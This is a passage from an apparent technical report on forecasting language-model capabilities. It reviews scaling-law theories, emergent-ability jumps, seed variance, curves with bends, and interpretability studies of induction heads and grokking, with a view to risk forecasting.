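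A model can learn to use a token n places back only if the training text contains enough evidence that it matters. With D tokens of text, chance alone produces correlations of about 1 / √D, which hide any weaker real ones. The longest distance at which the model can detect a real correlation, n*, is where 1 / n^β equals 1 / √D, so n* grows as D^(1/2β). If the model quickly learns to make good use of everything within that distance, its loss is about H(n*), and

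L − E ∝ 1 / D^(γ/2β)

Cagnetta and colleagues measured both properties in TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and in WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

| Text | γ | β | Predicted data exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 0.325 | 0.88 | 0.185 ± 0.013 |
| WikiText | 0.265 | 0.94 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |

They then trained GPT-2-style transformers on both collections, and LLaMA-style ones on TinyStories, using slices of text of different sizes. The losses fell at about the predicted rates. No constant in the prediction had been fitted to those curves, which makes this the most impressive result of any theory that starts from the data. The theory also passed a stricter test. When the researchers plotted a learning curve for each context length and rescaled the axes using γ and β, the curves nearly coincided.

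The prediction depends partly on neural networks. There are far too many possible contexts to count, so Cagnetta and colleagues estimated γ from the losses of trained models at short context lengths. Different architectures, including Mamba, gave consistent values, so the estimate probably reflects the text.

*Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore, 2026) raises the more serious objection that the data analysis ignores the irreducible loss. Leaving it out made Kaplan and colleagues' exponents too small, and could have done the same here. The tests were also small. The longest useful distance was only a few tens of tokens, or about a few sentences, while current models train on trillions of tokens with context windows of 100,000 tokens or more. The theory covers only the case where data is the bottleneck, so it doesn't predict the exponent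 for model size or compute.

### Exponents set by the network

The data theories imply that different texts should have different exponents. Liu and Gore, whose proposed data exponent of one third came up earlier, argue that generic features of a transformer fix all the exponents, and that the text affects only the constants in front:

L = E + a / time^(1/3) + b / width + c / depth

Training time is the learning rate added up over all training steps. Width is how many numbers the network uses to represent each token, and depth is the number of layers. Each of the three terms has its own explanation.

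The time term comes from softmax, the function a transformer uses to turn scores into probabilities. The transformer uses softmax in the output layer, to choose the next token, and in attention, the part of each layer that sets how much weight each earlier token gets. An option's probability gets close to 1 only when its score is far above all the others, so the scores must keep growing during training.

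Let s be the typical size of the scores. Once s is large, the network is nearly certain in most cases, and the remaining loss comes from near-ties between the top two options. The share of cases that still count as near-ties is proportional to 1 / s, and so is the loss. Training increases s at a rate proportional to the slope of the loss, which is proportional to 1 / s², so s grows as the cube root of time. The loss therefore falls as 1 / time^(1/3).

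The argument doesn't depend on how common different words or skills are, but it does need cases where the right answer is close to certain, along with some near-ties. *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* (2026) states that the exponent of one third holds only in an intermediate regime, after the scores have become large. Runs with a learning rate below the best value may not reach that regime, so poor tuning could hide the pattern in a small ladder.

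Liu and colleagues looked for this process inside Pythia models. Loss fell as a power of training time, with exponents close to one third. The scores in some attention layers grew at the matching rate, but the scores in the output layer did not. They then trained a small model to copy another model's scores directly, which removes the output softmax from the training objective. The attention scores still grew at roughly the cube root of time, and the loss again ended with a one-third slope. Earlier work by the same group had attributed the exponent to the output layer. The exponent stayed the same when the explanation changed, which is good for the forecast but also shows that a matching exponent is weak evidence for any particular cause.

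The width term comes from superposition, where a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap and interfere. The average squared overlap between random directions is 1 / width, and the loss falls at the same rate. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) tested this in a toy model with adjustable overlap. The exponent barely depended on the data when superposition was strong. When it was weak, the network left out the rarest features and its loss depended on how often they occurred, much as in the quantization model. Which explanation is right may therefore depend on how strong a network's superposition is.

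*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, reports a fitted width exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04 for public language models, but cautions that the fit doesn't identify what drives the loss throughout the network. It proposes testing this by changing the width or the feature statistics and checking whether the measured interference predicts the change in loss.

*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) attributes the depth term to averaging. It found that most layers make small, similar adjustments to the same result. If their errors are independent, averaging over twice as many layers halves the squared error, so the loss falls as 1 / depth. If the layers were instead following a smooth path in small steps, the loss would fall as 1 / depth³. The study couldn't rule out other mechanisms that would give the same exponent. *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity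 In Attention* (2026) adds that the earlier study didn't explain why the layers are similar, and that a rival theory, based on a simplified form of attention, traces the effect of depth to power laws in the data.

We can convert these terms into the quantities in a normal loss curve. The number of parameters, N, is about 12 × width² × depth. The best shape keeps width proportional to depth, so N grows as the cube of width, and the width and depth terms both fall as 1 / N^(1/3). When each training step uses new text, time is roughly proportional to the number of tokens, so the data exponent is also 1/3. Putting α = β = 1/3 into the earlier expression αβ / (α + β) gives a compute exponent of 1/6 when compute is divided optimally between parameters and tokens.

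### How well the fixed exponents fit

Liu and Gore fitted their formula to Pythia, to the recovered Chinchilla losses, and to Farseer, a family that another group designed and trained. They fixed the exponents at the theoretical values, then checked what happened when the fitting program could choose them freely:

| Models | Quantity | Theory | Free fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | Training time | 0.33 | 0.31 to 0.37 |
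| Chinchilla | Width | 1 | 0.87 ± 0.06 |
| Chinchilla | Depth | 1 | 0.97 ± 0.20 |
| Chinchilla | Training tokens | 0.33 | 0.34 ± 0.01 |
| Farseer | Parameters | 0.33 | 0.30 ± 0.01 |
| Farseer | Training tokens | 0.33 | 0.349 ± 0.009 |

The agreement is good for time and data across three families, but weaker for model size. The width exponent is about two standard errors below 1, and Farseer's size exponent is about three standard errors below one third. Liu and Gore call these values broadly consistent with the theory. That seems fair as a description of the pattern, but too generous if the exponents are supposed to be exact.

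They also left out the 10 Chinchilla runs trained on the least text, out of 245, and the 80 Farseer runs with the highest loss, out of 404. They say the formula applies only to well-trained models. That is consistent with the theory, but the fits therefore don't test the formula on the small, briefly trained models that often make up a ladder.

Fixing the exponents makes the irreducible loss easier to estimate. Fitting the version with parameters and tokens to the Chinchilla runs gives an irreducible loss of 1.762 ± 0.003, with a tenth of the uncertainty in the refit with free exponents. This fit predicts a loss of 1.84 for a model with a trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens, about halfway between the 1.79 from Chinchilla's published constants and the 1.88 from the refit.

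The small margin is misleading, though. Fitting the version with separate terms for width and depth to the same runs gives an irreducible loss of 1.785 ± 0.006. The two estimates differ by 0.023, several times either margin, even though both assume the theory is true. A forecaster who fixes the exponents should widen the margin at least enough to cover that gap, and further to allow for the theory being wrong.

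The fits also suggest that the ratio of width to depth in the ladder models isn't critical. For Chinchilla, the best ratio is about 64, but any ratio from about 20 to 180 raises the reducible loss by less than 5%.

### A test with no power laws in the data

Barkeshli and colleagues tested whether power laws in the data are necessary. They built a random graph of 8,192 points joined by about 53,000 randomly placed links. A walker keeps moving from its current point to a randomly chosen neighbour, and a small transformer has to predict where it goes next. Points have about 13 neighbours on average, all equally likely as the next step, so the data lacks ordinary text's pattern of a few very common words and many rare ones.

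The loss still followed a power law. The average exponent was 1.03 for model size and 0.75 for data. An exponential curve, the main alternative tested, had a mean squared error about 7 times larger than the power law for size and 24 times larger for data. Building the graph so that a few points had very many links made little difference, even though this does put a power law into the data.

This rules out the claim that a power law in loss always comes from one in the data. It's weaker evidence about language, because a power law isn't very surprising in this setting. Simply counting how often each point followed another would give a data exponent of 1, since sampling error shrinks at that rate. Barkeshli and colleagues also note that power laws might develop inside the network even when the data has none.

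They then made the data gradually more like language. They started with sequences in which each token depends only on the one before, then used text generated by one-layer and two-layer transformers, and finally used real web pages. They trained two-layer transformers by the same method in every case.

| Training data | Size exponent | Data exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Walks on a random graph | 1.03 | 0.75 |
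| Text in which each token depends only on the last | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Text from a one-layer transformer | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Text from a two-layer transformer | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Web pages | 0.50 | 0.41 |

The exponents clearly change with the data while the network stays the same, which is a problem for a theory of fixed exponents. Its supporters can partly explain this, because the softmax argument needs cases where one option is nearly certain, and a walker with 13 equally likely next steps doesn't provide them in the output layer. The data exponent moves towards one third as the text becomes more realistic, but the size exponent for web pages is still well above that.

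The training method seems to matter too. For models trained on web pages, the size exponent was 0.50 with a method that adjusts the starting weights and learning rates to the network's width, and 0.35 with the standard method. Context length and batch size also differed between those experiments, and Barkeshli and colleagues describe the result as preliminary. They suggest that ideal tuning at every size might even remove the power law for model size, because small models often fail to learn things they could represent.

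Their reanalysis of the Chinchilla runs is another reason for caution. When they fitted a separate curve for each model size, the data exponent was mostly between 0.3 and 0.6, whereas Chinchilla's formula assumes it is the same for every size. The results also depended on which range of runs they included in the fit, and ordinary confidence intervals don't account for that choice.

### What the theories predict in numbers

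The choice of theory hardly matters when extending the curve to more compute. Ten times the compute removes about 32% of the reducible loss with Liu and Gore's exponent of 1/6, compared with 30% for Chinchilla's published fit (exponent 0.154) and 34% for the refit. Suppose the best model in a ladder has a reducible loss of 0.50. After a thousandfold increase in compute, the remaining reducible loss would be 0.16 with Liu and Gore's exponent, 0.17 with the published fit's and 0.15 with the refit's. These values differ by much less than the published and refitted values of the irreducible loss, which are 0.12 apart.

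The theories disagree far more about data. This table shows how much of the data-limited part of the loss disappears with ten times as much text:

| Source of the exponent | Data exponent | Loss removed |
|---|---|---|
| Cagnetta and colleagues, WikiText | 0.141 | 28% |
| Cagnetta and colleagues, TinyStories | 0.185 | 35% |
| Quantization model, with a size exponent of 0.34 | 0.25 | 44% |
| Chinchilla, published fit | 0.28 | 48% |
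| Liu and Gore | 0.33 | 54% |
| Chinchilla, refit | 0.37 | 57% |

Liu and Gore suggest that each camp could be right about a different stage of training. Early on, the network's predictions are still spread over many tokens, softmax is almost linear, and the exponent depends on the data. Later, the predictions become sharper and the one-third law applies. If so, a ladder of briefly trained models would show too shallow a slope, and a forecaster who extended it would underestimate the improvement from more text.

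### Observations that would separate the two camps

The most direct test would be to train the same network on texts with different statistics, for long enough to reach the later stage, and fit each curve with its own irreducible loss. The slopes should differ as γ and β predict if the data determines the exponent, and should all be close to one third if the network does. A first step that takes little compute would be to refit Cagnetta and colleagues' existing curves with an irreducible term.

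Training on repeated text would be another good test. Liu and Gore hold that the number of training steps limits pre-training, so further passes over a large and varied enough dataset should keep reducing the loss. Cagnetta and colleagues hold that the number of unique tokens limits how far back in the text a model can learn to use context, and that further passes can't reveal correlations that the dataset is too small to show. The result would also be useful to developers who are running out of new text.

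Researchers can also keep the data fixed and change the network, but the results conflict. Kaplan and colleagues found that LSTMs and transformers have very similar exponents, which Sharma and Kaplan cite as support for the theory that the exponent depends on the data. Gundlach and colleagues later measured different exponents for the two. *Coupled Scaling* (2026) lists more cases on each side. In a study of networks that predict the forces between atoms, the exponents for size, data and compute all depended on the architecture. In a study of machine translation, the data exponent mostly stayed the same when researchers changed the architecture, filtered the text or added noise, though adding machine-translated text made it worse. The translation result does not clearly support either side, because neither the network nor most changes to the data had much effect.

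Liu and Gore predict that mixture-of-experts models will keep the same exponents and differ only in the constants. A ladder of such models, with at least three sizes and long training runs, would test this prediction on an architecture that developers use.

### How far this supports a forecast

Several quite different mechanisms lead to a power law plus a constant, which gives some reason to extend a loss curve past the largest model in the ladder. The support is strongest when the planned model shares the ladder's text, architecture and training method, when every run is well tuned and past the early stage of training, and when model size and data grow together. None of the theories gives a reliable scale at which the curve would bend, and forecasters still need to test the fit on the largest ladder models.

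These theories give much less help with forecasting a particular skill. The manifold and softmax arguments concern only the average loss. Only the quantization model includes skills, and Michaud and colleagues suggest that one could forecast a skill by estimating how often it would help to predict the training text. As an invented example, suppose a skill helps with one token in a billion and a model needs 1,000 examples to learn it. The model would learn it after a trillion tokens. If the skill were three times rarer, the model would need three trillion. If model size grows in proportion to the data, that means nine times as much compute, so a fairly small error in the estimated frequency could move the forecast by a whole generation of models.

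For a dangerous skill, a forecaster knows neither number. Nobody has a list of the passages that the ability to plan a cyberattack would help a model predict, and the only attempt to measure such frequencies used very small language models. Michaud and colleagues also acknowledge that skills may build on one another, so a common skill could arrive late because it depends on a rare one. Post-training adds skills through rewards, which a skill's frequency in the pre-training text doesn't capture. A developer can therefore use these theories to support a forecast of loss, but not to predict when a particular skill will appear.

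## Testing whether a skill will arrive as a jump

Theory gives forecasters little idea of when a particular skill will appear, so they have to test the risk of a jump by experiment. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected the best-known examples in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. As compute grows, the score stays near chance, then rises well above it. They conclude that nobody could have predicted such an ability by extrapolating from the small models' scores.

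Most of their examples use few-shot prompting, in which the model sees a few solved examples before the question. The table shows the training compute of the first model to score clearly above chance. TruthfulQA tests whether a model avoids common misconceptions, and Word in Context tests whether it can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences.

| Task | Model family | Training compute |
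|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting 3-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Adding and subtracting 4- and 5-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| MMLU | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| TruthfulQA | Gopher | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Word in Context | PaLM | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

Results on the Word in Context benchmark show how a flat curve can mislead. The largest GPT-3 model scored no better than chance when given one solved example, and its developers suggested that the design or the training objective might be to blame. A PaLM model with a similar design and more compute later succeeded. But it was trained with about eight times as much compute as the next smaller PaLM model, so the results don't show whether the skill appeared suddenly or gradually between them.

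The scale at which a skill appears also depends on the training recipe. Google's 62-billion-parameter PaLM beat chance on 14 tasks on which GPT-3 and Google's LaMDA, each more than twice its size, scored near chance. Elicitation methods can also start working only above a certain scale. Asking a model to write out its reasoning beat ordinary prompting only when training compute reached about 10²³ operations, so a developer who tested the method on a ladder of small models would have dismissed it.

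### How a score can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that many of these jumps come from the choice of score. An exact-match score counts an answer as correct only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and errors are independent, its score on answers of n tokens is:

exact-match score = pⁿ

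With 30 tokens, steady progress on each token looks like this:

| Accuracy per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Exact-match score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 6.0 | 0.1% |
| 0.90 | 3.0 | 4% |
| 0.95 | 1.5 | 21% |
| 0.99 | 0.3 | 74% |

A developer who plotted only the last column would see almost nothing and then a steep climb. A small test would also miss the first model's rare successes.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether a jump can come from the way answers are scored, using four GPT-3 models on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Accuracy on the longer answers jumped at the largest model. When they scored the same outputs by how many tokens would have to change to correct each answer, performance improved smoothly with model size. With more test problems, even the smallest model's accuracy was above chance. The evidence for smoothness is limited, though, because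 the two largest models differed 26-fold in size and the trend could bend between them.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" examined the jumps that others had reported on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Over 92% of them appeared under one of two scores, exact match or a multiple-choice score that gives no partial credit. For LaMDA, the jumps disappeared when the multiple-choice score was replaced with the Brier score, which measures the squared error in the probabilities a model gives to the options. The paper also made image classifiers that improved smoothly appear to jump, by giving them credit only for classifying several images in a row correctly.

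Wei and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. On six BIG-Bench tasks, loss on the correct answers was already improving in small models while the usual scores stayed flat. They replied that some jumps occur on classification tasks, where the answer doesn't have many parts. The Brier score results weaken that reply, because a multiple-choice score also has a sharp cut-off.

The formula pⁿ is only a rough guide. Suppose a model gets every token right on 80% of problems and every token wrong on the rest. Its per-token accuracy and exact-match score are both 80%, whereas the formula gives an exact-match score of 0.1%. To convert one score into the other, a forecaster needs to know how errors cluster.

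### What the objection leaves standing

Schaeffer and colleagues do not claim that real jumps are impossible, and a jump caused by a strict score can still matter in practice. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) asks whether an ability should still count as emergent if it jumps on a pass-or-fail score but improves steadily on a finer one. For someone judging a danger, the answer depends on whether partial success is harmful. If an attack has 30 steps and fails when any step fails, the strict score is the right measure of the danger.

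The steadier score is still useful because it can show progress towards the jump, but converting it into a chance of completing the whole task magnifies errors. If the forecast accuracy per step is 0.95 and the true value could be between 0.93 and 0.97, the chance of completing all 30 steps could be between 11% and 40%.

The number of chances to correct a mistake matters even more. A model that succeeds at each step 80% of the time has a 0.1% chance of finishing all 30 steps. If it notices every failure and gets one independent retry per step, its chance of passing each step rises to 96%, and its chance of finishing rises to 29%. In a test that allows no retries, the jump could therefore appear only in a much larger model than the first one that poses a danger.

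Some jumps remain even when researchers use a continuous score. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) plotted results on MMLU and C-Eval, a similar set of exam questions in Chinese, against pre-training loss. Accuracy began to improve only once the loss fell below a certain level. Two continuous scores, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score, began to improve at the same level. This is good evidence that the choice of score doesn't explain every jump, but at that point the models may have learned how to answer a multiple-choice question rather than the subject matter.

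### When training runs disagree

Most scaling charts show only one training run at each model size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) show that this can make a gradual change look like a jump. They trained many copies of the same model with different seeds, the random numbers that fix a model's starting weights and the order of its training data. At certain sizes, some copies learned a skill well and the others hardly learned it. The share that learned it rose as the models grew.

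In their main experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. They trained 200 copies at each size, varying the number of layers and the width separately. At many sizes, the scores formed two clusters, one low and one high. The most common score jumped at a certain size, while the average score, the share of copies that scored above 20%, and the average score of those copies all rose more smoothly.

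One part of the change was sudden. No copy succeeded with fewer than three layers or, in the tests that varied width, fewer than two attention heads per layer. At that minimum size, a cluster of copies succeeded, but most copies succeeded only at much larger sizes. In a separate counting task, models with one layer did almost perfectly on the lengths they had trained on, but every copy failed on longer sequences, however wide the model was.

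If a developer trains only one model at each size, a gradual rise in the chance of learning a skill can look like a jump. Suppose that the share of random seeds that produce a model with the skill is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% at five successive sizes. There is a 57% chance that the results will show a clean jump, with failures up to one of the first four sizes and successes at every larger size. Most of the remaining results would go up and down, and the developer might dismiss them as noise.

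Changes in the share of copies that succeed can also make a skill seem to get worse with scale. In the counting task, the average score fell and then recovered as the models became wider. The successful copies kept improving, but fewer copies succeeded at the intermediate widths.

A strict score alone doesn't explain the two clusters. Zhao and colleagues still found two clusters when they rescored the addition models by the highest loss on any token of the correct answer, averaged over the test problems. This measure changes continuously as the model's probabilities change.

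Training runs that differ only in their random seed can also learn a skill at different times. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 small transformers with identical settings. All of them learned to copy repeated sequences, but the slowest took about 1.3 times as many steps as the fastest. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports sudden learning at random times in Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters, using ten seeds per size. The paper links this sudden learning to the models' attention patterns.

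### What the Qwen experiment can show

Training a large language model hundreds of times would be too expensive, so Zhao and colleagues started with Qwen2.5 models that had already finished pre-training. They replaced the weights of the last attention layer and the output layer with random ones, then trained the whole model further on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. They repeated this with 80 different sets of random weights for each mixture.

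When MMLU questions made up 5% of the mixture, most copies of the 0.5-billion-parameter model scored near zero. At 10%, the copies split into one cluster near zero and another at or above 25%, the score from guessing. Above 20%, all 80 copies scored around 25% or higher. The clusters at 10% also appeared in the loss on the correct answers. In a statistical test, the probability of such a clear split was below 0.001 if the true distribution had a single peak.

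A score near zero is worse than guessing, so the model failed to give valid answers. The split therefore depends largely on whether a copy relearned the answer format, and only partly on how much knowledge it recovered. The distribution of training loss across copies had a single smooth peak, so the loss did not predict the split in test results.

The 1.5-billion-parameter model was more reliable. With 10% MMLU questions, its copies consistently scored around 25% or higher. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to size, but the larger model also made five passes through the training data, compared with two for the smaller one, so the comparison can't separate the two causes.

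The experiment shows that random starting weights in the last layers can decide whether a real language model performs a task, even when every copy has the same earlier layers and training data. But the success rate of the 80 copies can't show how often a planned full training run would succeed. All the copies inherited what Qwen had already learned, which removes most of the randomness found across 80 separately trained models. On the other hand, the researchers deliberately damaged the model and gave it little data for recovery, which could make failure more common.

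A third experiment trained small models from scratch to turn English statements into questions, and results varied more between copies of the larger models. The models could learn the correct grammatical rule or a shortcut that works only on simple sentences, such as always moving the first auxiliary verb. With three layers, most copies scored around 70% on sentences that require the correct rule. With six layers, most scored 100%, but some scored zero because they had learned the shortcut. Larger models may therefore learn rules more firmly, though not all copies learn the same rule.

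### Curves with a bend

Ordinary power laws can't describe a curve that stays nearly flat and then falls steeply. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, propose a formula that joins several power laws smoothly. With one bend, it is:

y = a + b × x^(−c₀) × (1 + (x / d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

Here y is the error and x is the quantity that grows, such as compute or training data. The error approaches the limit a, and b sets the starting level. The bend is at x = d. Well below it, the last bracket is almost 1, so the reducible error falls with exponent c₀. Well above it, the exponent is c₀ + c₁. A smaller f makes the bend sharper. Each further bend adds another bracket and three more constants.

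The formula also shows why a bend can be hard to predict. The table shows how far the reducible error falls below the original power law for two made-up bends that both raise the exponent by 0.9.

| Largest x in the data | Gentle bend (f = 0.5) | Sharp bend (f = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth of d | 0.4% | 0.00% |
| Half of d | 10% | 0.01% |
| At d | 27% | 6% |
| Twice d | 52% | 46% |
| Ten times d | 87% | 87% |

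A forecaster who can measure the error to within 1% would notice the gentle bend well before reaching it, but wouldn't notice the sharp bend until x was about 80% of d. Both bends lead to the same result at ten times d, so the size of the eventual improvement doesn't determine how much warning the forecaster gets.

Caballero and colleagues found the same problem in a real task, four-digit addition by a transformer. Its curve bends sharply at about 415 training examples. They averaged more than 1,000 seeds at each point but could extend the curve accurately only when they included points up to at least 720 examples, well past the bend. They then simulated the curve without noise, as if they had infinitely many seeds, and still needed points up to about 415. Averaging more seeds can therefore help a forecaster recognise a bend sooner, but not predict a sharp one from far away.

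The formula gave the most accurate extrapolations on 69% of the vision tasks and 75% of the language tasks tested, while the next best formula won on 14% and 10%. But the points used for fitting usually included the area around a bend, so these results show that the formula can continue a curve whose bend is already visible, not that it can predict a new bend. A formula with enough bends can also fit almost any smooth curve.

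The 2026 version by Caballero and colleagues handles several quantities at once, such as model size and training steps. The position of a bend in one quantity can then depend on the others. For a bend that depends on both model size N and training data D, the bracket becomes:

1 + (Nᵘ × Dᵛ / d)^(1/f)

The exponents u and v set how much N and D each count, and the bend is where Nᵘ × Dᵛ = d. If a skill follows this pattern, a small model trained on more data may pass the same bend as a larger model trained on less. A developer could then find the bend by including some very long runs in the ladder, without training a large model. This wouldn't work if the small model were below the minimum size for the skill, as the one-layer counting models were.

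The unified formula gave the best extrapolations on 61% of vision tasks and 89% of language tasks, though there were only nine language tasks. Caballero and colleagues also tested it on an odd-or-even task like the one Michaud and colleagues used, in which the answer depends on only four of 40 bits. Neither loss nor error visibly improves for the first few hundred training steps, yet the formula predicted the later results accurately. To do so, it needed data points close to each bend, even in a simulation without noise. The newer formula lets forecasters approach a bend from more directions, but they still need data from near the bend.

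### A test procedure

The forecaster should first write down what would count as having the skill, such as completing half of a fixed set of tasks with certain tools and a certain number of attempts. This threshold should be absolute. Howe initially counted a skill as having arrived when a run reached half of its own best score, but had to abandon that definition because one unusually high result late in a run could change the arrival date.

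Each model in the ladder needs at least two scores. The strict score should measure success at the dangerous task, allowing as many retries as a real user would have. The continuous score could be the loss on the correct answer, or the loss on its hardest token if one mistake ruins the whole answer. If the strict score jumps while the continuous one improves steadily, the forecaster can fit a trend to the continuous score and convert its predictions into strict scores. If both jump, a better score won't solve the problem. For multiple-choice tests, recording how many answers are in a valid format also helps distinguish learning the format from learning the subject.

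The smallest model sizes should have several seeds, because repeated runs take the least compute at those sizes. With too few seeds, the test can miss a skill that only some runs learn. If one seed in ten learns the skill, five runs have a 59% chance of missing it, 20 runs have a 12% chance, and it takes 29 to bring the chance below 5%. Even one success shows that a model of that size can learn the skill.

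The forecaster should plot the score of every training run at each model size, as well as the average. If the scores form two clusters, the forecaster should fit one curve to the share of runs that succeed and another to the scores of those runs. Suppose these curves predict a 70% chance that the planned model will learn the skill and score about 60%, and a 30% chance that it will fail and score about 5%. The average is 43.5%, but hardly any model would score close to that. If the skill is dangerous, the developer should prepare for a score of about 60%.

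The next step is to fit curves with and without a bend and test both on the largest ladder models. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) notes that most methods produce a single best curve even though extrapolation is inherently uncertain. That uncertainty matters here because even if a straight line fits every point, the curve could bend sharply just beyond the last one.

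Forecasters therefore have to estimate the probability of an unseen jump partly from other tasks. Suppose that 6 of 40 comparable tasks jumped during the next tenfold increase in compute. A reasonable starting estimate is 15%, which the forecaster could raise if the continuous score has begun to move or if a few seeds have succeeded. Suppose also that the planned model has a 5% chance of reaching the threshold without a jump and a 50% chance with one. The overall chance is then 0.85 × 5% + 0.15 × 50%, or about 12%, compared with 5% if the forecaster ignored the possibility of a jump.

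Comparable tasks are hard to choose, and so few tasks scale predictably that two reasonable lists could give very different rates of jumps. Stating the list and the resulting probability is still better than drawing one smooth curve, which implies that the probability of a jump is zero.

Any rule meant to warn of a jump must itself be tested. Howe settled on a rule before training new models, then measured how early it gave a warning, how often the skill appeared within the predicted interval, and how often the rule gave a false alarm. Early warning has to be measured separately from accuracy. A rule based on training loss predicted the order in which 30 runs would learn the skill as well as a rule based on an internal signal did, but its median warning came only 50 steps ahead, compared with 975 for the internal signal.

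To measure false alarms, Howe trained models that could not learn the skill, either because it was of no use on their training data or because they had too few layers. The internal signal gave no false alarms in the first artificial language. In a second language, where the signal was useful for another purpose, it gave a false alarm in all 10 runs where the model could not learn the skill. Before relying on such a warning, a developer should therefore test it on models that can't learn the skill but are trained on data much like that of the planned run.

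## Looking inside the network for the cause of a jump

A test score can show that a model has gained a skill, but not what changed in the network to produce it. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of which computations inside a network cause its behaviour. Researchers have traced the internal change behind a jump for a few simple skills, which makes it possible to ask whether someone watching the network could have predicted those jumps.

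Each attention layer of a transformer contains several attention heads that run in parallel. For every token, a head calculates how much weight to give each earlier token, then passes on information from the tokens with the most weight. These weights form the head's attention pattern. A circuit is a group of heads or other components that together carry out one identifiable computation.

### Induction heads

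The best-known circuit continues a sequence that has appeared before. Suppose a story mentions the Dursleys, and the tokenizer splits the name into "Durs" and "leys". When "Durs" comes up again, the circuit makes "leys" more likely as the next token. This takes two attention heads in different layers. The first adds to each token a record of the token before it, so "leys" is marked as following "Durs". The second, called the induction head, finds an earlier token whose record matches the current token, in this case "leys", and raises its probability. The rule works for any pair of tokens, even random ones.

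Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers, the largest with 13 billion parameters, through training at Anthropic. To measure how much a model gains from context, they compared its loss on the 500th token of a passage with its loss on the 50th. Early in training the difference was less than 0.15. Between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens it rose to about 0.4, so the model typically gave the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at the later position. After that the difference hardly changed, and it was nearly the same for every model with more than one layer. Induction heads formed during the same period, and the training loss had a small bump then.

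Two things that happen together may both have some other cause, so Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture to let a single layer combine each token with the one before it. One-layer models normally never form induction heads or gain much from context, but with this change they did both, and deeper models did so earlier than usual. The team also switched off individual heads in small models and found that induction heads provided almost all of the benefit from context in the simplest ones, which have only attention layers.

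Olsson and colleagues had no such knock-out tests for the largest models, and only about 15 checkpoints of each, so the evidence at that scale is mostly about timing. They point out that the network might be learning a more general ability to combine layers at the time of the jump, which would produce induction heads and other useful circuits together.

Kaplan and colleagues found that one-layer transformers don't follow the same scaling law as deeper ones, and Olsson and colleagues suggest that this may be because one-layer models lack induction heads. A ladder that included one-layer models would mix networks that can run this circuit with networks that can't.

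Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, analysed a simplified transformer on a minimal task and found theoretically that the time until an induction head appears grows with the square of the context length. Doubling the context would therefore make the wait about four times as long. A forecaster would still have to observe the jump at one context length to predict it at another, because the result gives only the ratio between the two times.

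### Grokking on modular addition

Grokking is a jump in a network's accuracy on new examples that comes long after it has learned its training examples perfectly, without any new training data. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied it in a one-layer transformer that learned addition modulo 113, where sums wrap around to 0 after 112, so 100 + 20 gives 7. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest. Test accuracy stayed low until around the 10,000th pass through the training data, then rose to almost 100%.

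By examining the finished network, Nanda and colleagues worked out the method it had learned. The network turns each number into an angle on a circle, so that adding numbers becomes adding rotations. It then scores every possible answer c to the sum of a and b with terms of this form:

cos(w(a + b − c))

Here w sets how far around the circle each step of one moves. The term is largest when c is the right answer, but for any single w some wrong answers score almost as high. The network therefore adds the terms for five values of w, which peak together only at the right answer. Removing these five components from the output reduced the network to guessing, while removing everything else slightly improved its performance.

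Knowing the method let the team measure progress that the test score didn't show. The restricted loss measures how well the network does with only the five components. The excluded loss measures how well it does on the training pairs with those components removed, which indicates how much it relies on memorised answers.

| Passes through the data | Change inside the network | Test loss |
|---|---|---|
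| 0 to 1,400 | It memorises the training pairs | High |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | The addition circuit forms; restricted loss starts to fall and excluded loss rises | High and flat |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | The memorised answers fade | Falls suddenly |

The last stage depends on weight decay, a training setting that steadily shrinks the weights. The circuit can perform the task with smaller weights than memorisation needs, so weight decay favours it. Without weight decay or something similar, the networks never made the jump.

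Most of the internal change therefore happened while the test loss was flat. But Nanda and colleagues could calculate the restricted loss only because they had already found the five components in the finished network. They also acknowledge that they had no general way to tell how far the measure must move before the jump comes. So they could not predict when the jump would come, even with a nearly complete explanation of a very small network.

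### Sparse attention patterns in Pythia

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Vatsal Baherwani and four colleagues at New York University looked inside language models trained on ordinary text for the change that causes a jump. They used 50 training runs of Pythia models, with ten seeds at each of five sizes (14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters). Each run has 154 saved checkpoints, most of them 1,000 steps apart.

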